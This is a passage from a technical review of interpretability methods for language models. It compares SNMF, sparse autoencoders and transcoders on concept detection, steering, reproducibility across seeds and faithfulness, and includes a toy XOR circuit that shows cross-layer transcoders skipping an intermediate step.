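Much of the newer work on circuit tracing uses per-layer transcoders. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained them for Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model that takes both images and text. They found features that combine visual and semantic concepts only in the higher layers. Features on image positions are hard to label because those positions have no corresponding word, so the researchers added maps of the image regions that the vision encoder attends to. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the method to models of cell biology.

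Mazur and colleagues used transcoders on FLUX.1, which generates images by removing noise in several steps. Their graphs reproduced a known pattern, in which the text prompt drives the early steps and the emerging image drives the later ones. An image has no single output token to explain, so each graph covers one feature at one position and one step. Even so, a typical graph for an image feature had about 10,000 nodes. Merging nodes that represent the same feature at different positions reduced this to about 1,000, but merging can hide contributions that cancel between positions.

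## Tests of whether the features detect and steer concepts

A feature correctly labelled "historical documentation" should respond to text on that subject, and amplifying it should make the model write about that subject. Shafran and colleagues tested SNMF features in both ways and compared them with SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

### Detecting a concept

GPT-4o-mini first describes each feature from the passages that contain it most strongly. For each description, the researchers generate five sentences that express it and five neutral sentences on unrelated topics. They run all ten through the model, compute the cosine similarity between the feature and the activations at every token, and keep the highest value in each sentence. The detection score compares the averages of these values:

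detection score = ln(average over concept sentences / average over neutral sentences)

If a feature's average response is 0.30 on concept sentences and 0.10 on neutral ones, its score is ln 3, or about 1.10. A score of zero means the feature responds equally to both, and a negative score means it responds more to the neutral sentences.

Shafran and colleagues use cosine similarity because each feature has its own test sentences, and a plain dot product would also reflect the size of the activations on them. The score still depends on the ratio of the averages, not the difference between them. Averages of 0.03 and 0.01 score 1.10, while 0.90 and 0.60 score only 0.41. Each average covers only five sentences, so one very strong match can raise it substantially.

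The text for fitting SNMF came from 20 concepts on Neuronpedia, a public website of model features and their labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten sentences about each concept. Shafran and colleagues compared the resulting features with three alternatives, using the last one only for steering:

| Method | Source of the features | Features compared |
|---|---|---|
| SNMF | neuron activations on the 200 sentences | 100 |
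| Public SAEs | MLP outputs, from the Llamascope and Gemmascope collections | 100 chosen at random per layer |
| Small SAEs | neuron activations on the same 200 sentences | 100 |
| Difference-in-means | 72 concept sentences and 72 neutral ones | one per concept found by SNMF or an SAE |

More than 75% of SNMF features scored above zero. SNMF generally scored as well as the public SAEs or better, and higher than the small SAEs. In Llama, its average score was 2.99 at layer 0, 0.81 at layer 12, 2.35 at layer 18 and 0.48 at layer 31. The scores are logarithms of ratios, so the typical feature matched concept sentences about 20 times as strongly as neutral ones at layer 0, but only 1.6 times as strongly at layer 31. Shafran and colleagues suggest that scores are high at the first layer because attention has mixed less information into each token there. Fitting more features, up to 400, usually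 raised the scores, though it lowered them at layer 12 of Gemma.

This test is easy because the prompt specifies that each neutral sentence be on "a completely unrelated topic". A feature for music in general would pass under the label "violins", because it would separate sentences about violins from sentences about tax. The test also treats every method's features as plain directions, so it leaves out the SAE's encoder, whose thresholds are meant to remove weak false matches.

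### Steering towards a concept

In the steering test, the model continues the words "I think that" while the researchers amplify one feature. A multiplier that barely affects the model's output for one feature can ruin it for another, so they choose each feature's strengths by how much the model's predictions change. They measure this change with KL divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities with their original values, and search for the strengths that produce seven chosen levels of divergence. They sample eight continuations for each strength with each sign, giving 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 texts per feature.

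GPT-4o-mini then grades each text from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × concept × fluency / (concept + fluency)

The harmonic mean of the concept and fluency scores penalises steering that produces the right words in broken sentences. A text with 2 for concept and 0.5 for fluency scores 0.8, whereas the ordinary average would be 1.25. Each feature's score is the one from its best combination of steering strength and sign.

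The supervised baseline, *difference-in-means*, needs no dictionary:

direction = average activation on concept sentences − average activation on neutral sentences

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is their difference, (2, 0). The direction also includes any other difference between the two sets of sentences. If the concept sentences happen to be more formal, for example, the direction will partly encode formality. Shafran and colleagues think such noise is worst in early layers, where token representations contain little context.

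SNMF steered better than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested in both models, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. Its average combined scores in Llama were nevertheless low:

| Llama layer | Average score, out of 2 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

A perfectly fluent text would reach 0.45 with a concept score of only 0.25. In early layers, the main problem was poor fluency. Steering there often expressed the concept strongly, but the change spread through all the later layers and damaged the text.

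Even these averages may be too high, because the best of 14 combinations can score well through lucky samples as well as good features. Shafran and colleagues describe no separate set of texts for confirming the choice. All the methods benefit from this selection, so it affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

### How fair was the contest with SAEs?

The public SAEs in this experiment reconstruct MLP outputs, so the result doesn't show that SNMF beats the more common SAEs on the residual stream. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) later ran nearly the same steering test on residual-stream SAEs in the same two models. They compared these SAEs with a mixture of factor analysers, which divides the activation space into regions and steers by moving the stream vector towards a region's centre. It scored roughly twice the median SAE score on Gemma and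 about a third above it on Llama, except at layer 8 of Llama. They didn't test SNMF, and because SNMF and the mixture of factor analysers were each compared with a different kind of SAE, these results can't show which of the two steers better.

The small SAEs work on the same neuron activations as SNMF, so the two methods no longer differ in location. But the SAEs were trained on only 200 sentences, perhaps a few thousand tokens, which is far less text than researchers normally use. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 SAEs and evaluated 2,520 saved versions to find good settings. A weak sparsity penalty left the features too dense, and a strong one caused many of them to stop activating. On Gemma they gave up selecting for sparsity and chose the version that least disturbed the model's predictions. SNMF's better results therefore show that it copes better with very little data, but they are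 little evidence about SAEs trained in the usual way.

The public SAEs had enough data, but the way their features were chosen put them at a disadvantage. SNMF had only 100 features to describe a narrow collection of text, so those features had to capture prominent patterns. The researchers drew the 100 SAE features at random from far larger dictionaries that cover general text, where many features are rare or specialised. The SNMF features also came from sentences written by GPT-4o-mini, which are likely to resemble the generated test sentences in style.

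Labels also make the comparison unfair. In the detection test, the public SAE features kept their Neuronpedia labels, while the SNMF features received new ones based on the coefficient matrix. A good feature with a poor label scores badly. In the later layers of the steering test, the labels for every method came from the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses. This treats the methods alike but makes the test partly circular, since the direction's immediate effect on the logits influences both the label and the generated text.

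The automatic judge seems adequate for ranking texts. On 50 texts, its grades had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human grades, which supports its ordering of the texts more strongly than its exact scores.

In concept-erasure experiments by Suslik and colleagues, an SAE-based method removed more knowledge than SNMF edits to the MLP layers did. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe SNMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and note that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. This assessment seems fair, but it isn't independent, since Shafran and Geva co-wrote the survey.

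### Simple baselines and AxBench

Shafran and colleagues adapted their steering test from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark built to compare SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and supervised directions. *AxBench* uses the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer.

AxBench's detection test is harder than the one above because some of its negative examples contain a word related to the concept but use it in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, such an example might mention a bank that lends money. A method therefore has to recognise the concept and not just a related word.

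In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions, and a judge grades each answer on the concept, fluency and following the instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a fluent answer about the right concept scores zero if it ignores the instruction. Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half, so that lucky samples don't inflate the result.

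Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection, and SAEs did worse than it at both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues also introduced a supervised method that learns one direction to both detect and steer a concept. It was competitive on both tests, so the weak SAE results don't mean that single directions are useless for steering.

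AxBench took its concepts from the labels of public SAE features, so every concept has a feature that supposedly represents it. But if the label is wrong, the SAE has to steer towards a concept its feature never represented, while difference-in-means learns from new examples of whatever the label describes. AxBench therefore measures an SAE together with its automatic labels, and either may cause a poor score.

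### Choosing features that steer

Several later studies tested whether SAEs do better when researchers choose features more carefully. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) proposes an output score, which checks whether amplifying a feature promotes the tokens that its direction should promote. Discarding features with low output scores raised average steering success in the later layers of both Gemma-2 models, while discarding the same number at random did not.

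Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels as well. They treated each SAE feature as a classifier for posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. The feature predicts a tag such as "baseball" if it is active on more than a chosen share of a post's tokens. To measure the match, they adapted the F1 score:

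score = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + w × false alarms + misses)

If a feature responds to 8 of 10 baseball posts and to 4 other posts, its ordinary F1 score (w = 1) is 16/22, or 0.73. Jørgensen and Hansen set w according to how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, their settings make w about 10, and the score falls to 0.27. They chose this heavy penalty on false positives by trial and error, adjusting it to raise the concept grade in steering tests. After dropping rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

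On Gemma-2-9B, these features steered far better than the SAE features in AxBench. For several of the Stack Exchange sites, they came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices. They scored below prompting overall but nearly matched it on the concept grade alone. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so features chosen because they respond to a topic usually also promoted it.

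The comparison with LoRA is less reliable than the comparison with prompting, in which both methods used the same labels and instructions. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on the new ones. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

The selected SAE features steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, which shows that the random choice of features matters. An SNMF comparison that drew SAE features at random may therefore have underestimated what a careful user could get from the same SAE. But the selected features are the best 50 pairs from dictionaries of about 131,000 features, so their success doesn't show that a typical SAE feature steers well.

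Other work is less encouraging about typical features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features in a 9-billion-parameter model that had already passed a check for activity on the task and for some effect on the output. The share that failed to reach the required effect at any tested strength ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features only by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour also works poorly. Features with directions close to that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, which the paper connects with feature splitting. If a concept is split over several features, the most correlated one is only one of several useful candidates.

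Selecting features carefully uses labelled data, which makes an unsupervised method less appealing. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods when the concepts are known in advance and SAEs for exploring what a model represents. The same reasoning applies to SNMF, which also finds features without labels.

### Benchmarks beyond steering

*SAEBench* (2025) compares SAE designs on other measures, including feature absorption, automatic labelling and the removal of unwanted knowledge. Its sparse-probing test, as described in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), limits a simple classifier to a few SAE features and measures how accurately it recognises attributes such as a text's language or a person's profession. High accuracy means that a few features carry the concept.

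Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue that benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to separate better SAE designs from worse ones. They generate artificial activations from known features, including correlated and hierarchical ones, so they can check directly whether an SAE has found them. One design used matching pursuit, a procedure that chooses features one at a time for each input instead of relying on a simple encoder. This design improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features.

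*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tests whether a method can isolate a variable that the model uses in its reasoning. For example, researchers take the part of the hidden vector for Paris that a method assigns to "country" and replace it with the corresponding part for Tokyo. If the method has isolated the variable, the model should now place Paris in Japan. SAE features did no better on such tests than the coordinates of the hidden vector itself. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they are not the MLP neurons that SNMF groups, so the result is not evidence about SNMF's starting point.

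Shafran, Ronen and colleagues reproduce some of the scores. The raw coordinates column in this table gives the result of learning which coordinates to exchange. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labelled examples to learn new axes for the space, so that a few axes hold the variable. The multiple-choice task concerns the position of the correct answer.

| Model | Variable | SAE | Raw coordinates | DAS |
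|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 71.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 58.9 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 56.1 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Multiple choice | 64.9 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 56.8 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 57.6 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 65.6 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

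The SAE beat the raw coordinates in two of the eight cases, both by a small margin. The SAE features for each variable were chosen with supervision, so poor labels can't explain the result as they might in AxBench. More likely, the dictionary spreads these variables over many features or leaves part of them in its reconstruction error. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on new entries to the benchmark, methods that learned nonlinear transformations did substantially better. Some variables may not lie along straight directions, which would be a problem for SNMF and transcoders as well.

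### Transcoders against SAEs and neurons

In direct comparisons, transcoder features have generally been easier to label than SAE features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) tests each feature's label by having a language model use it to predict which passages activate the feature, or whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that do. At the same reconstruction loss and dictionary size, transcoders generally scored higher than SAEs, and their scores varied less between features. Skip transcoders also disturbed the predictions of the model being studied less than SAEs did. Both types showed similar feature absorption, although those measurements were noisy.

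These tests measure whether a label predicts a feature's activity, so they resemble SNMF's detection test more than its steering test. Dunefsky and colleagues, whose transcoders also compared well with SAEs, had a human rater judge whether the passages that activate each feature share a recognisable pattern. Both studies used single-layer transcoders.

Shabalin and Piotrowski come closest to comparing transcoders with SNMF. They compared transcoders with individual MLP neurons, keeping only the most active neurons on each token, on a sparse-probing benchmark of 113 classification tasks. Across eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the neurons did as well as the transcoder features or better on every model, but the transcoders did better on tasks that involve recognising particular two-word phrases.

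Shabalin and Piotrowski followed this up by testing 1,500 phrases and found that good detection scores can be misleading. The best neuron for each phrase ranked a text with the phrase above one without it 98.8% of the time on average. But in the passage that activated the chosen unit most, the transcoder feature was responding to the phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. A neuron for the word "machine" could separate texts containing "machine learning" from most other texts without representing the phrase. SNMF's detection scores could be misleading in the same way, because its neutral sentences are so different from the concept sentences. Groups of neurons might capture phrases that single neurons miss, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test groups.

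No study appears to score a CLT and SNMF on the same detection or steering test. Existing comparisons with SAEs don't show which is better, because SNMF beat SAEs mainly at steering, while per-layer transcoders beat them at predictable labels. A fair steering test would also have to account for the fact that an SNMF feature writes at only one layer, while a CLT feature can write at many. Amplifying all of a CLT feature's directions would give it more ways to affect the text, but amplifying only one would test only part of the feature.

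## Whether the features match the model's own computation

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between a feature that predicts something about the text, one that changes what the model writes, and one that the model computes with. For example, if the model computes with a "Texas" feature, later layers use it to produce "Austin". A feature can score well on detection, which tests prediction, and on steering, which tests the effect of changing the feature, even if the model doesn't compute with it.

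Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream both equal 1 when the text is about Texas and 0 otherwise, and later layers read only the first. A feature along the second coordinate detects Texas perfectly, but amplifying it doesn't change the model's output. A feature along both coordinates detects Texas and also steers the model towards it, although half of the feature plays no part in the computation. Researchers can't tell which coordinate the later layers read by observing activations on ordinary text, because the two always change together, so they have to change each one separately.

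Ameisen and colleagues use *mechanistic faithfulness* to mean how far the mechanisms in a description are the ones the model uses. They test it by making the same change in the description and in the model and comparing the results. This test is broader than asking whether each part is necessary. Models often run several mechanisms in parallel, so removing one that the model uses may leave the answer unchanged.

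### SAEs trained from different seeds

An SAE starts training with random weights, set by a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered the features the model uses, the seed shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds and counted the features each pair shared.

Two SAEs can learn the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match the features before comparing them. Their algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with a unique feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was maximised. They ran it once on the encoder templates and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

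The first two SAEs had 32,768 features each and were trained on the outputs of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They shared only 42% of their features, despite being trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The similarities between features fell into a high group and a low group, so a slightly different cut-off for a match would probably not change the results much. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

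Many of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that label to predict well when the feature would be active. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never learn that the first feature could be found. Still, features found with more of the seeds had better labels on average, so recurrence is some evidence of quality.

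Earlier work on GPT-2 found that SAEs with different seeds shared more than 90% of their features. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with L1 training than with TopK, even at the same sparsity. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. But high agreement doesn't show that the features are right, since SAEs trained with the same penalty could all make the same mistakes, such as absorbing a general feature into specific ones.

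SAEs may learn different features because the model has far more features than any dictionary can hold, and each SAE finds a different part of the list. If SAEs picked features at random, two that each held 10% of the list would share about 10% of their features, and two that each held half would share about half. Larger dictionaries would then agree more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because training doesn't pick at random and larger dictionaries may also split features in different ways. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

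The seed can also affect other results without anyone noticing. Another group used the same algorithm to match SAE features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, and reported success. The SAEs came from a public collection, and their developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the success probably depended on this.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*, a 2026 paper, makes a related distinction in its title. Two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well and still divide them into different features. Ablation doesn't easily settle which division is right, because removing a feature from either SAE will change the output if the feature's direction overlaps with a direction that later layers use. The change shows that the feature's direction matters,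 but the model may not treat it as one unit.

### Real neurons, grouped by their activity

SNMF has an advantage here because its features are groups of the model's own neurons, and the model's weights determine what each group writes to the residual stream. Shafran and colleagues contrast this with SAE features, which they describe as not grounded in specific mechanisms of the model. But SNMF groups neurons because they are active together on a chosen text, and neurons can be active together without the model using them together.

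For example, suppose one neuron responds to weekday names and another to capital letters. On a text made up only of weekday names, both have an activation of 1 on every token, so a single feature (1, 1) reproduces the activations exactly and looks like a weekday feature with two neurons. If we add city names, which activate only the capital-letter neuron, one feature is no longer enough. Two features can fit the activations in several ways, including (1, 1) with (0, 1) and (1, 0) with (0, 1). If we allow only one neuron per feature, only (1, 0) with (0, 1) remains. The features we find therefore depend on the text, the number of features and the sparsity limit, even though the model stays the same.

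This is a practical concern because the published experiments used narrow texts, such as the 200 generated sentences in the steering comparison. Shafran and colleagues also tested fewer than 500 features per layer and expect that using more may reveal finer distinctions. Some of the groups they found would then probably split. The method provides no way to determine how many features would produce groups that match those the model uses.

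Neurons in the same MLP layer don't receive each other's outputs, so the model can use a group jointly only if a later component responds to their combined effect. The steering and weekday experiments show that amplifying the neurons together can change the model's output, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when the neurons activate at ordinary strength. A more direct test would ablate the group on text that activates it naturally and compare the result with ablating its neurons one at a time. If the separate effects added up to the joint effect, each neuron might be contributing independently rather than as part of a unit.

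A low reconstruction error wouldn't settle whether the features match the model's own computation, since both pairs of features in the example have an error of zero. We also can't tell from the published scores whether SNMF would find the same groups if it were run again. When Shafran and colleagues compared starting points, the average steering scores at layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.45 from random numbers, 0.47 from k-means and 0.41 from singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table. These differences are small, given that scores varied by about 0.3 between features. Detection scores were also similar at most layers, but at layer 31 k-means scored 0.85 and the other two about 0.48.

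Shafran and colleagues conclude that SNMF is robust to the choice of starting point. This seems right for the quality of the features, but different groups of neurons could produce similar averages. The seed experiments showed that SAE features can be easy to interpret and still not recur. Paulo and Belrose's procedure for matching SAE features would also work on SNMF features, and it would be a much better test of whether they recur from different starting points.

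### Perturbation tests of CLT graphs

A CLT's attribution graph predicts which later features will change when an earlier one does. This is a stronger claim than an SAE or SNMF provides, and it is easier to test. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training text might compute the MLP outputs differently from the model, and so fail to match them on unfamiliar text. They therefore treat attribution graphs as hypotheses and check them by changing features in the real model.

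Changing a cross-layer feature can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, and that in the real model, layer 3 writes its 1 in response to layer 2's output. If we add 1 at layer 2, the model will add 1 at layer 3 by itself, so adding the feature's layer 3 contribution as well would add 2 there instead of 1. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the changed MLP outputs in advance for a range of layers and hold them at those values, while later layers run normally.

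They first ablated each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence along all paths through the graph predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation strength. The indirect paths therefore carry information about the model.

They then checked how well the graph predicts effects between features. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's predicted influence on another and the effect of ablating it was 0.72. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no effect, or the reverse. A rank correlation measures only whether larger predictions go with larger effects, so it would still be perfect if every effect were half as large as predicted. The test also ignored signs, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly predicts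 which features raise others and which lower them.

Some of the agreement is also nearly guaranteed, because once attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same vectors that the graph uses. Ameisen and colleagues say that the real test is of indirect effects. If A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A will almost automatically inhibit B, so the informative result is whether C also falls. The figure of 0.72 covers all pairs, so it may be higher than the figure for indirect effects alone.

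The hardest test compares the real model with the whole local replacement model, which uses stored errors to match the real model's outputs on the original prompt. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and compared how the residual stream responded in later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

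A cosine of 0.8 means an angle of about 37 degrees. If the real response has length 1, and the predicted response has the same length but points 37 degrees away, then

error = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

The two figures are what we would expect if, after a single layer, the replacement model got the size of the response about right and the direction only roughly right. The errors grow considerably with each further layer, much faster in size than in direction, and larger dictionaries do worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes go wrong because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation factors fixed, whereas the real model recalculates them.

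Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities close to those of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Their error was lower one layer after the change, but for the largest per-layer transcoders it grew slightly faster over later layers, perhaps because their paths are longer. The CLT's large advantage in replacement score therefore doesn't come with a similar advantage in faithfulness.

The published case studies may have succeeded despite the replacement model's rapid drift because their checks were coarse, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. They usually changed a whole group of features at once, looked only at whether later features and outputs rose or fell, and reported the layer at which the change had the greatest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. For example,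 in the graph for the acronym "DAG", inhibiting the single feature for writing A in second place had little effect at a strength of −1 but a visible effect at −5. This evidence supports some trust in short paths in a CLT graph, but a path through many layers needs its own experiment.

### A circuit with its middle step missing

A CLT can also be wrong in a more specific way. Since its early features can write to any later layer, it can produce a later MLP's output without the intermediate result that the MLP needed. Researchers demonstrated this with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes

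(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR ("exclusive or") is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which gives the answer:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If c and d are equal, g and h are both 0, and i is 0 whatever a and b are. The network needs two steps because neuron i's only inputs are the first layer's outputs.

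The researchers trained a CLT and a pair of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reproduced every output perfectly. The transcoder for the second layer read e, f, g and h, as the network does. The CLT had no active features in the second layer, and its eight active features in the first layer wrote the outputs of both layers.

Four of the eight each recognise one of the four inputs for which the answer is true. One way to recognise the input in the example would be

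feature = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 1 for that input and 0 for the other 15. A feature like this can write the right values for e, g and i all at once. The other four features recognise that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding outputs. Together they make a lookup table with the correct answers and no second step.

If we delete the first layer's outputs before they reach the second layer, the network's i falls to 0, but the CLT still gives i = 1 because its first-layer features have already read the inputs. A graph made from this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to the answer and leave out the XORs, even though the network can't compute the answer without them.

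### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

In the CLT's sparsity penalty, tanh(c × D × a), a is a feature's amount and D the combined length of its decoder directions. Take c = 1, an amount of 1, and outputs of length 1 for each of e, g and i. A description with two steps could use one feature for e and g and another in the second layer for i. The feature for e and g has D = √2, so the total penalty is

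tanh(1.41) + tanh(1) = 0.89 + 0.76 = 1.65

The shortcut uses one feature for all three outputs, so its D is √3 and its penalty is tanh(1.73) = 0.94. Having the first feature also write the final answer adds 0.05 to the penalty, whereas a separate second-layer feature would add 0.76. Both descriptions reconstruct the outputs perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, which leaves out a step.

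The penalty is also lower with a single feature when several layers repeat the same Copenhagen direction, and in that case one feature is a fair summary. The penalty works the same way when a later layer computes something new from what an earlier one wrote, and a single feature then hides that step. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of this in their example. In the graph from per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the model really works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

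A CLT could skip a step on common inputs even if doing so on every input would take too many features to be practical. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the hand-built network would need 20 neurons in its first layer and one in its second, but a table with one feature for each true case would need 1,024 features. The researchers accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger settings. However, the penalty counts only active features, so a large dictionary has room for many table entries.

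Another objection came from a critic who cared about faithfulness only to the extent that an unfaithful circuit makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The critic suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the network gives e = 2 and i = 1, but the lookup feature written above has a score of exactly 0 and stays off. The researchers replied that a circuit could match the model on unfamiliar inputs and still be unfaithful, just as two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They seem right about the definition of faithfulness, but the critic's test is more relevant to someone who only needs to predict the model's behaviour.

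### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

The same researchers trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, using 100 million tokens and about 10,000 features per layer. If the penalty draws computation into early features, the CLT should have more active features in the first layers than in later ones. It did, and the first layer often had more than three times as many as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly across layers, had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't come only from GPT-2's activations.

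They also compared graphs for Gemma-2-2B from a public CLT and public per-layer transcoders. They report using 60 prompts in one place and 45 in another. For each prompt, they added up the positive contributions to the model's top prediction, starting from the lowest layer. With per-layer transcoders, the total rose fairly steadily through the model. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

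The researchers call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models. A CLT is also meant to shift features towards early layers, because it represents a repeated concept once, in the layer where it first appears. This shift would therefore occur even if the CLT never skipped a step. The Gemma comparison has a further weakness because different groups trained the two tools, which may differ in other ways.

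Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph has two important groups of features near the end of the model. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs such as "edit" and "build". Together they make "sell" almost certain. This suggests that the model combines memorised text from the licence with general grammar.

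The CLT graph also has features for saying "sell", but they connect mainly to features in the lowest two layers, many of which only identify tokens or are active on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart there to the features for present-tense verbs. Someone who had only the CLT graph would probably conclude that the model reproduces the licence from memory and uses no general grammar.

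Tests on other text suggest that the verb features represent something real. They were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 generated prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction in the licence from "sell" to "selling", and caused a similar change in an invented licence that the model can't have memorised. This is good evidence that the features' direction affects verb forms, including in the memorised text.

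These results don't quite show that the per-layer graph is right. The researchers concede that the model might use a shallow lookup table here, in which case the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would be faithful and the extra structure would be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. Critics also questioned whether one missing feature shows a general bias or only a gap in one CLT. The toy network proves that the bias can occur, and the licence is a plausible example of it. It is still unknown how often the bias changes the explanation of a real prompt.

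### Possible repairs

The researchers thought the most promising fix was to measure the decoder length separately at each layer and add the results. Writing to another layer would then add its full decoder length, so the shortcut feature's D in the XOR example would rise from 1.73 to √2 + 1 = 2.41. But tanh is almost flat at these values, so the shortcut's penalty would rise only from 0.94 to 0.98, still far below the 1.65 for the two-step description.

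The change would work better with a smaller c, because tanh is nearly linear close to zero. With c = 0.1, the penalty is 0.240 for the two-step description and 0.237 for the shortcut, which removes nearly all of the shortcut's advantage. But the penalty then behaves much like L1 and shrinks strong activations again. Another researcher who tried the separate lengths on a Qwen 3 model saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers, and found c harder to set. This result fits the arithmetic, but it comes from only one informal trial.

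Another fix would let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, though a CLT could still skip steps within that range. Penalising uneven numbers of active features across layers is riskier, since it could make the CLT produce spurious features for a layer that does little. The researchers also suggest rewarding features that follow the activity of the model's own neurons. They hadn't systematically tested any of these changes.

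For now, the best check is to block the later of two layers from receiving the earlier one's output, as in the XOR network. If both layers are only repeating the same feature, the behaviour should survive. If it fails, the later layer was using an intermediate result, and a graph that doesn't include one is missing a step.

### Testing a CLT on a known mechanism

Researchers can also judge a CLT by using it on a task they already partly understand. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with GPT-2 Small and the prompt about a war that began in 1711. Its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares the CLT's features with neurons that Hanna, Liu and Variengien identified in 2023. These neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it, whatever the starting year is.

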